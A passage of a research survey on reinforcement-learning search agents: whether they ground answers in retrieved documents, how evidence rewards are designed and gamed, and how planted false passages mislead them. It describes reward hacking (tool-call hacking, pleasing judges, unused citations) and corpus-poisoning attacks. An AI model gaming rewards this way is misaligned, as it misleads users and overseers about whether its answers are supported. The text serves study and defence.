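| Link | What should hold | How they score it |
|---|---|---|
| Thought to query | The query follows from a gap in the reasoning just before it | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, and an entailment model |
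| Retrieved text to thought | The next reasoning is a valid summary of the search results or deduction from them | Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a smaller judge |
| Thought to answer | The last piece of reasoning supports the answer | Whether the answer's words appear in that reasoning, and an entailment model |

An entailment model classifies whether one text follows from another. The smaller judge is Qwen2.5-14B, trained on verdicts from an earlier Claude model.

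The definition of the middle link requires the reasoning to be a valid deduction from the retrieved information, but the judge is prompted to check only whether the reasoning "considers" that information.

None of the three measures compares the answer with the documents. An agent could read the pages about the volcano, write that they don't name the team but that it remembers Hield playing for the Sacramento Kings, and answer "Sacramento Kings". This rollout could pass all three measures even though the documents don't support the answer.

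### How far the judges agree

One of the researchers hand-labelled 100 examples of the link from retrieved text to thought. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with 87% of the labels (Cohen's kappa 0.74) and the smaller judge with 91% (kappa 0.82), where a kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The examples all came from Search-R1 rollouts, and the judges may be less reliable elsewhere. On rollouts from a variant of Search-R1 trained with a format reward, the two judges agreed with each other on only 73% of NQ examples (kappa 0.38).

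The two scores differ more for the link from thought to answer. On NQ, word matching passed 80.8% of Search-R1's answers and the entailment model passed 58.3%. Zhou and colleagues kept word matching because the entailment model often rejected short answers that did follow from the reasoning. But word matching passes any reasoning that mentions the answer, however bad the argument.

Claude and the entailment model both checked the link from thought to query for Search-R1's NQ queries. Claude passed 93.5% of the queries and the entailment model passed 95.1%. They agreed on 94.7%, but the published kappa is only 0.058. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the small number of failures. However, the other three figures imply a kappa of about 0.5, so the published value is hard to interpret.

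### Results for released agents

Zhou and colleagues tested the released versions of Search-R1, ReSearch and DeSA. DeSA is the agent from *Beyond Outcome Reward*, and its training separates searching from answering. The table gives percentages for 7B models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the first two links, and the last column uses word matching.

| Agent | NQ, exact match | NQ, text to thought | HotpotQA, exact match | HotpotQA, thought to query | HotpotQA, text to thought | HotpotQA, thought to answer |
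|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 48.0 | 68.5 | 43.3 | 81.7 | 56.4 | 77.4 |
| Search-R1 with format reward | 48.8 | 24.1 | 43.6 | 82.7 | 23.6 | 12.2 |
| ReSearch, base | 39.6 | 70.7 | 40.6 | 80.8 | 58.6 | 91.2 |
| ReSearch, instruct | 41.5 | 69.2 | 43.5 | 71.5 | 56.7 | 84.6 |
| DeSA | 46.8 | 25.5 | 42.4 | 25.6 | 16.0 | 48.5 |

Search-R1's reasoning took account of the search results about two-thirds of the time on NQ and just over half the time on HotpotQA. ReSearch did slightly better, with a best score of 58.6% on HotpotQA. DeSA was almost as accurate as Search-R1, but its queries followed from its reasoning far less often, at 25.6% on HotpotQA. This contradicts Zhou and colleagues' claim that all the agents' queries follow well from their reasoning.

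In one example, Search-R1 failed on a question about the title of Louisa Goldman's husband. It retrieved a passage that named her and Samuel Sachs as the parents of the banker Walter Sachs, but wrote that there was no information about her husband. It then sent the same query again and answered "partner", which the passage gives as her son's position.

In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined Search-R1, ReSearch, DeepResearcher and ASearcher. Three experts labelled 190 rollouts step by step. GPT-4.1-mini, which agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.73, then labelled 28,493 more. The main measure was the share of reasoning steps whose factual content the retrieved documents support.

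A Qwen2.5-7B model given only a few examples in its prompt had the highest average share of steps supported by the retrieved documents, at 27%. All four agents trained by reinforcement learning scored lower. These averages include steps in which the agent plans a search or lists what it doesn't know, which documents can do little to support. When Search-R1 was summarising its findings, 63% of its steps had support. The trained agents use their documents mostly when restating them.

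Shao and colleagues also found that the trained agents often answered incorrectly even when they had good documents. Their accuracy was 31.6% when GPT-4.1-mini rated their documents clear and sufficient, and 8.4% when they answered without supporting evidence.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

Search-R1 with the format reward shows why a low score for using retrieved text can be misleading. Zhou and colleagues read its rollouts and found that after a search it often issued the next query without discussing the results. It also tended to search until it ran out of turns and then had to answer immediately, which explains its low score for the link from thought to answer.

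Yet this agent answered 48.8% of NQ questions correctly. The same model family scores 13.4% on NQ without search, and 29.7% after reinforcement learning without a search engine. Many of the correct answers must therefore have come from the documents, even though the agent seldom wrote about them.

Without using written reasoning, Cheng and colleagues tested whether agents relied on the retrieved text. They took rollouts in which an agent had searched and answered correctly, replaced the fact that gave the answer in the retrieved text, and counted how often the agent still gave its original answer. Their comparison agents included their own version of Search-R1, which earns a bonus for answering correctly without a search.

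| Agent | NQ, 3B | NQ, 7B | 2WikiMultiHopQA, 3B | 2WikiMultiHopQA, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to search, no training | 6.9 | 6.1 | 8.5 | 7.9 |
| Search-R1 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 5.0 |

Search-R1 changed its answer about 95% of the time, slightly more often than the untrained model. When a retrieved passage states an answer, the agent usually follows it, even though it isn't rewarded for doing so. The test only includes rollouts in which a retrieved passage contained the answer, so the 95% figure doesn't apply to all correct answers, some of which the agent gave from memory after the search found nothing useful.

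Deleting the retrieved text can fail to show that an answer depends on it. If the agent has already copied the answer into its reasoning, removing the source may change nothing, even though the answer came from that source. Cheng and colleagues also removed all the retrieved text just before the answer, in one test keeping the reasoning and in another removing it too. The verdicts were mostly the same, which suggests that this was a minor problem in their experiments. Deletion may also change an answer simply because the shortened text looks unlike anything the model saw in training.

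### Answering without opening the page

Agents that search the web, such as DeepResearcher, see only short snippets until they open a page. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, October 2026) measured how often current models stop at the snippets. It used 225 facts that had changed after the models' training, such as a footballer's club, so an answer from memory would usually be out of date.

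For each fact, GPT-5.6 Luna (a commercial model) and six configurations of open-weight models received the same ten stored search results, which always included the page with the current value. The share of searches after which a model opened no page was lowest for gpt-oss-120b, at 2.6%, and highest for Qwen3-8B, at 76.0%. The table gives percentages pooled across all seven configurations.

| What the model did | Stale answers | Unfaithful citations |
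|---|---|---|
| Opened no page | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Opened a page but didn't cite it | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Opened a page and cited it | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Walters and colleagues call a citation unfaithful if the cited page contradicts the answer. This definition is narrower than Wallat and colleagues', because it doesn't count a citation as unfaithful when the model remembers the right answer and cites a page that agrees. The labels are more reliable than most, since a person confirmed every unfaithful citation.

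The gap in the table may not come from reading alone, because the models also differ in ability. Qwen3-8B opened the fewest pages and was also the least accurate on open questions. Luna opened no page in 9.9% of searches with the stored results and in 53.6% with its own web search, but its accuracy was similar in both settings (91.8% and 93.5%). Walters and colleagues didn't vary how the models were trained, so the study doesn't show whether outcome rewards encourage models to read only the snippets.

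Search snippets are often enough to answer a question. They contained the current value for 90% of the company finance facts and 91% of the facts about people, but for only 8% of the changes to drug labels. For sports, snippets contained the current club for 72% of the facts and the old club for 70%. When the open-weight models answered sports questions from snippets alone, 20.2% of their answers were outdated, compared with 2.1% (1 of 48) when they opened and cited a page.

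Putting the right page into the prompt is a better test of whether reading helps. Walters and colleagues asked three models to check 50 outdated claims about players' clubs. When gemma-4-31b had to find the page itself, it accepted 14 of the 50 claims and never opened a page. With the page in its prompt, it accepted none. Accepted claims fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50 for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49 for Qwen3-8B.

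When users asked for sources, 27 of the 33 citations attached to stale answers led to a page that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of 694 for current answers. A user who followed the link would usually have noticed the error. Checking the link doesn't help if the source is out of date too. On 8 August 2026, Luna wrongly confirmed that Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive, citing an old article on the company's website, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

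A model doesn't always follow a page in its prompt. Walters and colleagues gave three models a player's current Wikipedia page and a fact sheet that named his former club, then estimated which club each model favoured at successive layers. When Qwen3-8B answered wrongly, the current club typically ranked higher at first but the former club overtook it in the last layers, so the page had influenced the model without changing its answer. Because the fact sheet named the former club, this doesn't show that the model answered from memory. Walters and colleagues didn't alter the layers to test whether this competition between the clubs caused the errors.

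## Rewards that pay for using the evidence

An evidence reward adds a second score to the outcome reward, which the agent earns by passing a check that what it writes is linked to the text it retrieved earlier. How much this helps depends on how training combines the two scores and how easily the agent can pass the check without using the retrieved text.

### Adding, gating and multiplying

Let *c* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *e* be 1 if the rollout passes the evidence check and 0 if it fails. Developers combine them in three main ways:

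- **Sum:** c + w·e, where *w* is the weight of the evidence reward.
- **Gate:** c if e = 1, and 0 otherwise.
- **Product:** c · (1 − α + α·e), so a correct answer always earns 1 − α and support earns the rest.

Suppose that on a hard question, an agent that searches carefully gives a correct answer supported by its documents 20% of the time, a wrong but supported answer 30% of the time, and a wrong, unsupported answer the other 50%. The agent could instead copy a sentence from the first page it finds, cite the page, and answer with a name from that sentence. This always passes the evidence check but gives the correct answer only 5% of the time. The table shows the average reward for each strategy with *w* = 0.5 and α = 0.3.

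| Strategy | Sum | Gate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful searching | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Copying and citing | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Under the sum, copying gets a higher average reward whenever *w* is above 0.3. Lowering *w* fixes this on average, but GRPO's normalization can undo the fix, just as it can magnify a small search penalty. If all four rollouts in a group are wrong and one passes the evidence check, that one gets an advantage of +1.73 however small *w* is. A single correct answer among three wrong ones would get the same advantage.

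A correct answer from memory earns 0.7 under this product but nothing under the gate, so the gate gives the agent a stronger incentive to use its documents. However, the gate also makes positive rewards rarer, so GRPO learns nothing from a larger share of groups. The agent also loses the whole reward under the gate if the checker wrongly rejects a supported answer.

### Small bonuses for each step

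VERITAS uses a sum with very small weights. Zhou and colleagues trained Search-R1's 7B base model with PPO and the reward

R = EM + 0.05 · (text to thought) + 0.02 · (thought to answer)

The two added terms are the scores for two of the three links. The 14B judge gives the first score, and the second comes from word matching. The table shows percentages averaged over the seven test sets.

| Training | Exact match | Text to thought | Thought to answer |
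|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.1 | 60.8 | 80.8 |
| With the text-to-thought reward | 44.7 | 69.7 | 86.9 |
| With the thought-to-answer reward | 43.9 | 65.2 | 86.5 |
| With both | 44.5 | 69.3 | 87.0 |

Zhou and colleagues report relative gains of about 14% and 7.7%. In percentage points, the version with both rewards gained 8.5 and 6.2. The text-to-thought reward alone raised the thought-to-answer score as much as rewarding that score directly, so the second reward added little.

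Accuracy did not fall, but the evidence that it rose is weaker. Three runs with the text-to-thought reward scored between 44.2% and 44.6%, but the baseline was a single released model. The gain is also smaller than the gap between Search-R1's published score and Xu and colleagues' reproduction of it.

Zhou and colleagues switched off the evidence rewards for the first pass through the training data and then phased them in. When they gave the text-to-thought reward from the start, the text-to-thought score reached 76.6%, but exact match was 43.3% instead of 44.7%. They describe this as reward hacking. The agent lost its gain in accuracy but still performed about as well as the Search-R1 baseline.

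A bigger concern is that the same judge gave both the text-to-thought reward and the final scores for that link. An agent that had only learned which phrases this judge accepts would show the same improvement. The word-matching test is even easier to satisfy.

### Tool-call hacking

*Proof-of-Use* defines tool-call hacking as an agent earning a high reward with well-formed tool calls and correct answers while its reasoning and actions do not depend on what the tools return. It lists two signs: the agent's calls may narrow to one tool or a fixed pattern, and its reasoning and answer may stay the same when the content of the results is changed.

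The evidence for the first sign comes from a version of DeepResearcher that the researchers retrained with additional tools. Web searches made up 94.6% of its calls, and page visits only 3.2%. But an agent can rely almost entirely on one tool and still read what it returns. For the second sign, the researchers replaced a search result with the single word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information, while the agent trained with Proof-of-Use marked the result as unhelpful and tried another tool. The researchers publish one such example and don't report how often this happens.

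In Proof-of-Use, every retrieved item has an identifier. After each tool call, the agent must state whether the result was helpful and, if so, cite the items it will use. The reward is the average of three terms, or −1 if the format is wrong:

- **Citation.** Each step earns +1 if the verdict and citations are consistent and the identifiers exist, and −1 otherwise.
- **Altered evidence.** For one randomly chosen step marked helpful, the program replaces the cited text with unrelated text and rewards a fall in the probability of the verdict "yes". For a step marked unhelpful, it inserts an invented passage on the right topic and rewards a rise.
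- **Answer.** This term is α · support + (1 − α) · correctness. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, scores how well the cited evidence supports the answer, and α falls as the model becomes more accurate.

The second term is the most original, but it tests the agent's verdict on a page rather than its answer. An agent could call a page helpful, change its verdict when the page turns into nonsense, and still answer from memory. The invented passages also need not be true, so the agent earns credit for accepting any relevant passage, even if it is false.

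The citation term checks only that an identifier exists, so it encourages the model to add citations it doesn't use. Because the reward adds its terms together, a wrong answer can also score well. Late in training, with α at 0.1, a wrong answer with perfect citations, full support and an altered-evidence score of 0.8 earns (1 + 0.8 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.63, while a correct answer from memory, without any search, earns 0.30.

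The trained 7B agent averaged 67.4% on the seven test sets according to a model judge, compared with 60.2% for DeepResearcher retrained with the same kinds of tools. Proof-of-Use first trains the agent to imitate rollouts written by GPT-5, which DeepResearcher's method does not do. Imitation alone reached only 41.9%, so reinforcement learning clearly mattered, but the comparison with DeepResearcher can't separate the effect of the evidence rewards from that of the imitation stage. Removing the support score made training unstable, and it often collapsed. Proof-of-Use does not report how often the final agent's answers depend on its documents.

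### Gates in two directions

MedAgent-R1 withholds credit for a correct answer unless the evidence summary is sound. For each claim in the summary, a small entailment model estimates the probability that a document cited for that claim supports it. If every claim scores above 0.7, the evidence score *f* is the average probability. If even one claim falls short or has no citation, *f* is −0.5. The full reward is

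R = c · [f > 0] + 0.2 · (share of relevant searches) + 0.5 · f − 0.1 · (searches / 8)

where the square brackets are 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues removed parts of this reward to find out what the gate contributes. The table gives percentages for the 7B model.

| Reward | Accuracy | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 74.6 | 31.8 |
| Full reward without *f* or the gate | 74.8 | 28.5 |
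| Full reward without the gate | 75.0 | 12.8 |
| Full reward | 75.1 | 4.7 |

Adding the evidence score removed more than half of the unsupported claims, and the gate removed more than half of the rest, with no loss of accuracy. The full reward also made open-ended medical advice safer. On 1,000 patient consultations, GPT-5.5 rated the safety of the answers at 50.5 out of 100 for the model trained by imitation. The score was only 51.3 after outcome-only training, but 64.5 after training with the full reward.

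This reward is still partly a sum, because *f* counts whether or not the answer is correct. A rollout with three relevant searches gets about 0.61 if the answer is wrong but the claims are well supported (*f* = 0.9), and about −0.09 if the answer is correct but one claim lacks a citation. On a question the agent can't answer, its best policy is therefore to write safe, well-cited claims. When Chen and colleagues doubled the weight of *f*, the agent began to hedge and accuracy fell to 74.1%.

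The researchers also checked for copying. The trained agent's sentences overlapped with their sources slightly more than those of the model trained by imitation (0.34 against 0.31, where 1 means identical text). Of the 50 rollouts the researchers read, 78% combined several passages. Removing the search penalty raised unsupported claims only from 4.7% to 5.8%, so the fear that an agent would search excessively and cite many documents per claim was mostly unfounded.

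Whether the agent learned to please the judge is tested better here than in VERITAS, because an entailment model gave the reward and GPT-5.5 did the final scoring. The entailment model missed about one in six unsupported claims on a small annotated set, but GPT-5.5's scores showed little sign that the agent had learned to exploit these misses.

The gate can't detect an agent that remembers an answer and then looks for a document that agrees. But the agent's accuracy fell sharply in the earlier test with missing documents, which suggests that it doesn't usually do this.

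Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, apply the condition the other way round, so that evidence earns credit only if the answer is correct. Before training, a language model splits each question into single facts with placeholders for the unknown names. The Hield question would become "X was the most valuable player of the 2015 Diamond Head Classic" and "X plays for Y". After a rollout, a judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2, checks the final response. A fact counts if

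- the response names everything the fact refers to
- the cited pages support the fact with those names filled in
- a chain of supported facts with shared names connects it to the answer.

These checks are called citation-aware rubric rewards, and the training method that uses them is C-GRPO. The reward for a rollout is

R = 0.7 · c + 0.3 · c · (share of facts that count / highest share in the group)

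The reward is a product, so a wrong answer earns 0 however well cited it is. A correct answer without citations still earns 0.7, so the agent keeps most of its credit for a correct guess. Because each rollout's share of supported facts is divided by the highest share, a correct rollout with only two of ten facts supported gets the full bonus if no other rollout did better.

The 4B agents first learned by imitation and then trained on 2,234 synthetic questions. The table shows their average percentage score on four tests of difficult web research.

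| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30.3 |
| Outcome reward | 28.7 |
| C-GRPO | 36.6 |
| C-GRPO without the check for names | 34.3 |
| C-GRPO without the check for a connected chain | 31.9 |
| C-GRPO with evidence credit for wrong answers too | 27.1 |

The last row is the most direct comparison in this literature between adding an evidence reward and gating it. Rewarding evidence in wrong rollouts made the agent worse than not rewarding evidence at all. Zhang and colleagues explain that when few rollouts in a group were correct, which was common early in training, some wrong ones received positive advantages. This is the normalization problem from the first example. Without the check for a connected chain, the agent learned to find names that matched single facts but were unrelated to the answer.

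To prevent the agent from citing pages it didn't use, the judge reads at most 20 cited pages. But the judge pools their contents, so the agent could still cite every page it opened, up to that limit. There is little sign that it does. On BrowseComp questions that all the compared 30B agents solved, the C-GRPO agent cited 4.3 pages on average, compared with 3.5 for the outcome-only agent.

Those questions contained 10.1 facts on average. The C-GRPO agent supported and connected 5.2 of them, compared with 4.0 for the outcome-only agent and 4.5 after imitation alone. Outcome training had reduced the support for correct answers, and even the best agent left about half of the facts unsupported or unconnected.

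A manual check found that the judge was right about 95% of facts and 98% of names. But the check covered only ten rollouts, all from the model trained by imitation, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning later taught the agent to fool the judge.

### Predicting reliance from inside the model

Unlike a deletion test, a judge that only reads a finished rollout can't show whether the documents caused the answer. Cheng and colleagues run deletion tests on a small sample of rollouts and train a classifier to predict the test results from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A second classifier predicts whether the model could answer the question without searching.

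Let *d* be the predicted probability that deleting the retrieved text would change the answer, and *b* the predicted probability that memory is enough. The Search-G1 reward is

- 1 + 0.6 · d · (1 − b) for a correct answer after searching, minus 0.02 if there was more than one search
- 1 + 0.5 · b for a correct answer without searching
- 0.05 for a wrong answer, and −0.1 for an invalid output.

The table works through some invented cases with correct answers and at most one search.

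| Question | What the model did | b | d | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | Answered from memory | 0.9 | – | 1.45 |
| Well known | Searched and relied on the page | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.05 |
| Obscure | Guessed from memory | 0.1 | – | 1.05 |
| Obscure | Searched, then answered from memory | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.05 |
| Obscure | Searched and relied on the page | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.49 |

The product of *d* and (1 − *b*) rewards document use only when the model needs the documents. But if every rollout in a GRPO group is correct and makes the same number of searches, (1 − *b*) scales all the bonuses equally, and normalization removes it. Training then pushes the agent to rely on documents as strongly for a well-known fact as for an obscure one. The factor still matters in mixed groups. Without it, the 3B agent's exact match on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell from 36.8% to 34.7%, and its searches per question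 rose from 2.8 to 3.1.

The classifiers go out of date as training changes the model. Cheng and colleagues tested them on the 3B agent at step 150, using a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Classifiers that were never updated scored 0.59 for *d* and 0.48 for *b*, while regularly refitted ones scored 0.88 and 0.79. Ordinary training could explain the decline, or the reward may have pushed the activations towards patterns that the old classifiers scored highly. Cheng and colleagues therefore refit both classifiers about every 25 steps, using fresh rollouts on 300 separate questions.

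This reward may discourage the agent from writing down what it finds, whereas AutoRefine and VERITAS encourage it to. A fact that the agent has already copied into its reasoning survives the deletion test, which lowers *d* and could lower the reward. Search-G1's agents wrote 43% to 44% fewer tokens than Search-R1's on Natural Questions, but they also searched less, so this doesn't prove that they were avoiding notes.

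On Natural Questions, the 3B agent scored 45.3% exact match with 2.1 searches per question, compared with 35.2% and 3.3 searches for Cheng and colleagues' version of Search-R1. In the altered-fact test described earlier, the agent kept its old answer in 3.4% of cases, compared with 4.9% for Search-R1. Its accuracy lead over the best competing method was small enough to be due to chance.

### What the checks cost

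The checks that need the least compute use small models or none. MedAgent-R1's entailment model runs locally, and its reinforcement learning took about 55 hours on eight GPUs. Search-G1 needs no judge during training. Refitting its classifiers requires at most 1,800 extra generated texts for every 16,000 rollouts, or about 11%, and scoring each rollout takes one extra pass through the model.

Language-model judges require more resources. VERITAS trained a judge twice the size of the agent on 27,000 examples labelled by a commercial model, and ran its experiments on 32 GPUs. C-GRPO makes two extra judge calls per rollout, or roughly 107,000 calls for the training run described above.

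All of these judges assume the cited page is correct. In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a judge that can look up evidence itself before choosing between two long answers. This could catch an error in a cited page, but it requires more searches. They rewarded the judge for good tool choices only when its final verdict was correct.

A more expensive check does not necessarily produce better-supported answers. Cheng and colleagues trained another agent with GPT-5 as the judge and had people evaluate its answers and Search-G1's to the same 600 questions. Search-G1's answers were both correct and supported 36.0% of the time, compared with 35.5% for the agent trained with GPT-5, a difference well within the margin of error.

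## When search results are misleading or false

All the evidence rewards described so far treat the retrieved pages as true. Real search results can fail an agent in at least four ways, illustrated here with the question about Buddy Hield's team.

| Kind of result | Example | Where agents encounter it in training |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | A page about the Diamond Head volcano | In almost every setup, because no retriever is perfect |
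| Outdated | A 2016 article that names the New Orleans Pelicans | On the live web. The 2018 Wikipedia is also out of date, but so are most of the reference answers |
| Contradictory | One page names the Kings and another the Pelicans | On the live web, and less often within one encyclopedia |
| Deliberately false | An invented page that names the Boston Celtics | On the live web, in unknown numbers, and rarely in Wikipedia |

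ZeroSearch's simulated "noisy" documents are mostly of the first kind. None of the developers discussed so far deliberately included pages with wrong answers in their training collection.

### Eight copies of one false claim

*ECHOSPEC* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) tested what happens when such pages appear. It used Search-R1's document collection and retriever, allowed up to four searches, and took 1,114 multi-hop questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Each question had a known primary passage that states the answer.

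For each question, a language model wrote short passages that asserted the same plausible wrong answer without support. Yang and colleagues added one, three or eight of these paraphrases to the collection and left the primary passage in place. They then measured *deference*, the share of questions an agent had answered correctly on the unaltered collection but now answered with the planted claim.

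A single copy overturned 29% to 48% of the correct answers given by Search-R1 and three Qwen2.5 models. Eight copies overturned 58% to 73% in five models without search training and seven released search agents. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model deferred on 63% of questions and the 7-billion-parameter model on 61%, so the larger model did no better.

One question asks when the person who employed William Flannery as an architect entered the publishing business. That person is William Randolph Hearst, and the correct answer is 1887. Search-R1 searched for Flannery, got three copies of a claim that the year was 1890, and answered "1890" without looking up Hearst.

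Yang and colleagues also planted the same passages with the correct answer in place of the wrong one. Accuracy was 17–26% without planted passages, 48–57% with eight true copies, and 5–9% with eight false ones. Search-R1 cut its searches from 2.5 per question to 1.9 in both cases. It stopped searching when a passage stated an answer, whether or not the answer was true.

### Whether reinforcement learning made it worse

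With eight copies, Search-R1 deferred 66% of the time, compared with 61% for the 7B model it was trained from. The main results table in the same paper gives 69% and 59%. Retraining the 7B model with Search-R1's method led it to defer 63% to 69% of the time across two runs.

The size of this effect is uncertain. The untrained model answered only about 200 questions correctly on the unaltered collection, so its rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Its prompt also allowed it to abstain, unlike Search-R1's official prompt. With the same prompt for both, and a retriever that skipped passages already shown, the rates were 66.0% and 60.1%.

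Results for other models are mixed. Exact-match training raised deference from 62.5% to 71.5% for a 3B Qwen model but lowered it from 70.0% to 66.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Outcome rewards clearly don't solve the problem and may make it somewhat worse.

Training on noisy results didn't solve the problem either. ZeroSearch, which was trained this way, had the highest deference of the seven released agents (72.9%). Learning to ignore useless pages apparently doesn't teach an agent to doubt a page that answers the question.

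### Finding the true passage

To find where the failure occurred, Yang and colleagues separated rollouts that retrieved the primary passage from those that didn't. The table gives percentages for the questions that each 7B agent answered correctly on the unaltered collection.

| Agent | Found the passage, one copy | Found the passage, eight copies | Deference with eight copies, passage found | Deference with eight copies, passage not found |
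|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search training | 52.6 | 20.1 | 30.8 | 69.7 |
| Exact-match reward | 72.0 | 31.2 | 33.7 | 81.9 |
| Reward that also penalizes wrong answers | 65.4 | 22.1 | 24.5 | 84.5 |

The agents deferred on 25% to 34% of questions when they found the primary passage and on 70% to 85% when they didn't. The false copies mislead the agents mainly by filling the top results, so the agents stop searching before the true passage appears.

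The exact-match agent's deference rose from about 35% with one copy to 67% with eight. If it had still found the passage 72% of the time, deference with eight copies would have been about 47%. By this rough estimate, the lower chance of finding the passage explains about 20 of the 32 points.

Agents that had the true passage still lost a quarter to a third of their correct answers, so Yang and colleagues are generous in concluding that agents weigh evidence well once they have it. The two groups of rollouts may also differ in other ways, because the passage is easier to find for some questions.

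Stopping early is only part of the problem. Yang and colleagues forced Search-R1 to search at least three times, with a retriever that skipped passages already shown. The model found the true passage about twice as often (29.5% of all questions, up from 14.0%), but its deference fell only from 64.4% to 55.5%.

The extra queries are often for the wrong thing. For example, Search-R1 was asked who wrote the song sung by the performer of *The Story*, and it read copies that named Tim Hanseroth. It then searched for his name, found that he writes songs for the singer Brandi Carlile, and gave him as the answer. The correct answer is Phil Hanseroth, which the agent could have found by identifying the performer first.

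### What clean training teaches

Suppose that in the training collection, the first passage that states an answer is right 95% of the time. Searching once more corrects half of the wrong answers but makes 4% of the right ones wrong, by bringing in a distracting page or using up the budget. The average reward is then 0.95 for stopping and about 0.94 for searching again, so training slightly favors stopping.

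If the first passage were right only 60% of the time, stopping would earn an average reward of 0.60 and checking would earn 0.78, so training with the same reward would favor checking rather than stopping. Exact match doesn't directly reward trusting the first answer the agent sees, but that policy earns more in a clean collection.

This doesn't mean that outcome training shortens searches, since the exact-match agent found the true passage more often than the untrained model, with one copy or eight. The agent learned to search until a passage answers the question, a strategy that works on Wikipedia.

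### Copies taken for independent sources

*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) uses the term *false corroboration* for treating several records from one source as agreement between sources. Under its definition, two claims are independent only if each traces back to accepted original sources and they have none in common. Search-R1 has little basis for judging independence because it receives passages without any information about their origin.

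*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) reports how often language models acting as judges accept a claim from news reports. The table gives these rates in per cent.

| Judge | One report | Three copies, one outlet | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies and a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 0 | 0 | 71 | 74 |
| phi4 | 21 | 62 | 90 | 82 |
| Gemini Pro | 64 | 61 | 76 | 0 |

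Llama 3.2 responded to the number of outlets and ignored the note. Gemini Pro responded to the note but accepted fewer claims than it did from a single report. It also rejected true claims about invented people, so it seems to have taken the note as a warning. None of the three models treated the copies as one report, which would have given the same rate as in the first column.

Repetition can also outweigh a better source. The models in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) normally preferred information from a government source to that from social media. They switched when two social media sources agreed, and the preference gap averaged 34 points. Repeating a single social media source produced a gap of 30 points.

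Filtering the retrieved passages did little against the planted copies. Yang and colleagues gave the untrained 7B model a cautionary prompt, a filter for near-duplicates, and a filter that merges pages with the same underlying structure, but deference stayed between 59% and 63%. TrustRAG, which removes clusters of similar passages, cut it to 22.8%, but accuracy rose only from 5.5% to 9.4% because deleting false copies doesn't retrieve the missing passage.

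### One false document against scattered records

In these tests, a single passage stated the true answer. The answer is harder to find in *DRNOISE* (2026) because no single record states it. Each of its 100 tasks has two sets of records that lead to the same answer. The researchers ran every task twice, and the second time they added one document that directly states a wrong answer.

One task asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. An agent has to combine certificate dates, vendor codes and delivery records to find the correct answer, Brindle Components. A false document, a short trade review, names Orison Fabrication instead.

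The table gives average percentages over three runs. The last column is deference, defined as before.

| Model | Accuracy without the false document | Accuracy with it | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 | 98.1 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0 | 5.7 | 61.3 |

These are general-purpose models run in a shared search program and were not trained like Search-R1, so we can't tell from the results what outcome rewards do. But the same weakness appears in models much stronger than those in most search-agent research.

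GPT-5.4 made 7.1 searches per task without the false document and 4.5 with it. It retrieved at least one true record in all 100 runs with the false document, but a complete set of records in only 16, compared with 45 without it. The number of complete sets is a rough measure, because the model answered about 81 tasks correctly without the false document, many more than 45.

When the researchers put all the original records into the prompt, GPT-5.4 answered every task correctly. When they also included the false document, it answered 91 of 100 correctly, so it could usually resolve the conflict once it had the evidence. In one run on the supplier task, however, it answered Orison Fabrication even though it had already retrieved enough to identify the correct supplier, Brindle Components.

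Specific instructions helped more than general ones. A general request to verify the answer raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 12% to 28%. Telling it to check summaries against the underlying records raised accuracy to 67%, but that instruction nearly reveals the trap. Deference varied less with the apparent source than one might expect. It was 84.0% for the trade review, 82.7% for an official audit report, and 54.3% for an anonymous forum post.

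Pages that directly answer the question are often right, so trusting one isn't unreasonable in itself. The models failed by rarely checking the page, even though the records were one or two searches away. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) found a similar weakness in agents that write long reports. Defenses applied before and after the research reduced the number of false conclusions but didn't eliminate them.

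### When every result is bad

*DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaces the search engine with a language model that writes one document per query. It controls three properties separately: whether the source looks trustworthy, whether the document is relevant, and whether its claims are true. It tests 12 systems on 200 questions each from HotpotQA and BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed document collection.

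Search-R1, AutoRefine, DR-Tulu, ASearcher and SpiqaDR, a 3B agent for scientific literature, were trained to search with reinforcement learning. DR-Tulu's reward came from grading its long reports against a list of criteria. The other six systems were versions of GPT-5 mini and nano with different amounts of reasoning. The table shows the percentage of questions each system answered wrongly.

| System | Good documents | All irrelevant | All false |
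|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, 7B | 19.5 | 79.2 | 89.5 |
| SpiqaDR, 3B | 30.5 | 52.2 | 79.8 |
| AutoRefine, 3B | 14.4 | 31.1 | 65.0 |
| DR-Tulu, 8B | 28.4 | 33.8 | 59.1 |
| GPT-5 nano, low reasoning | 19.5 | 37.2 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning | 15.0 | 24.8 | 26.0 |

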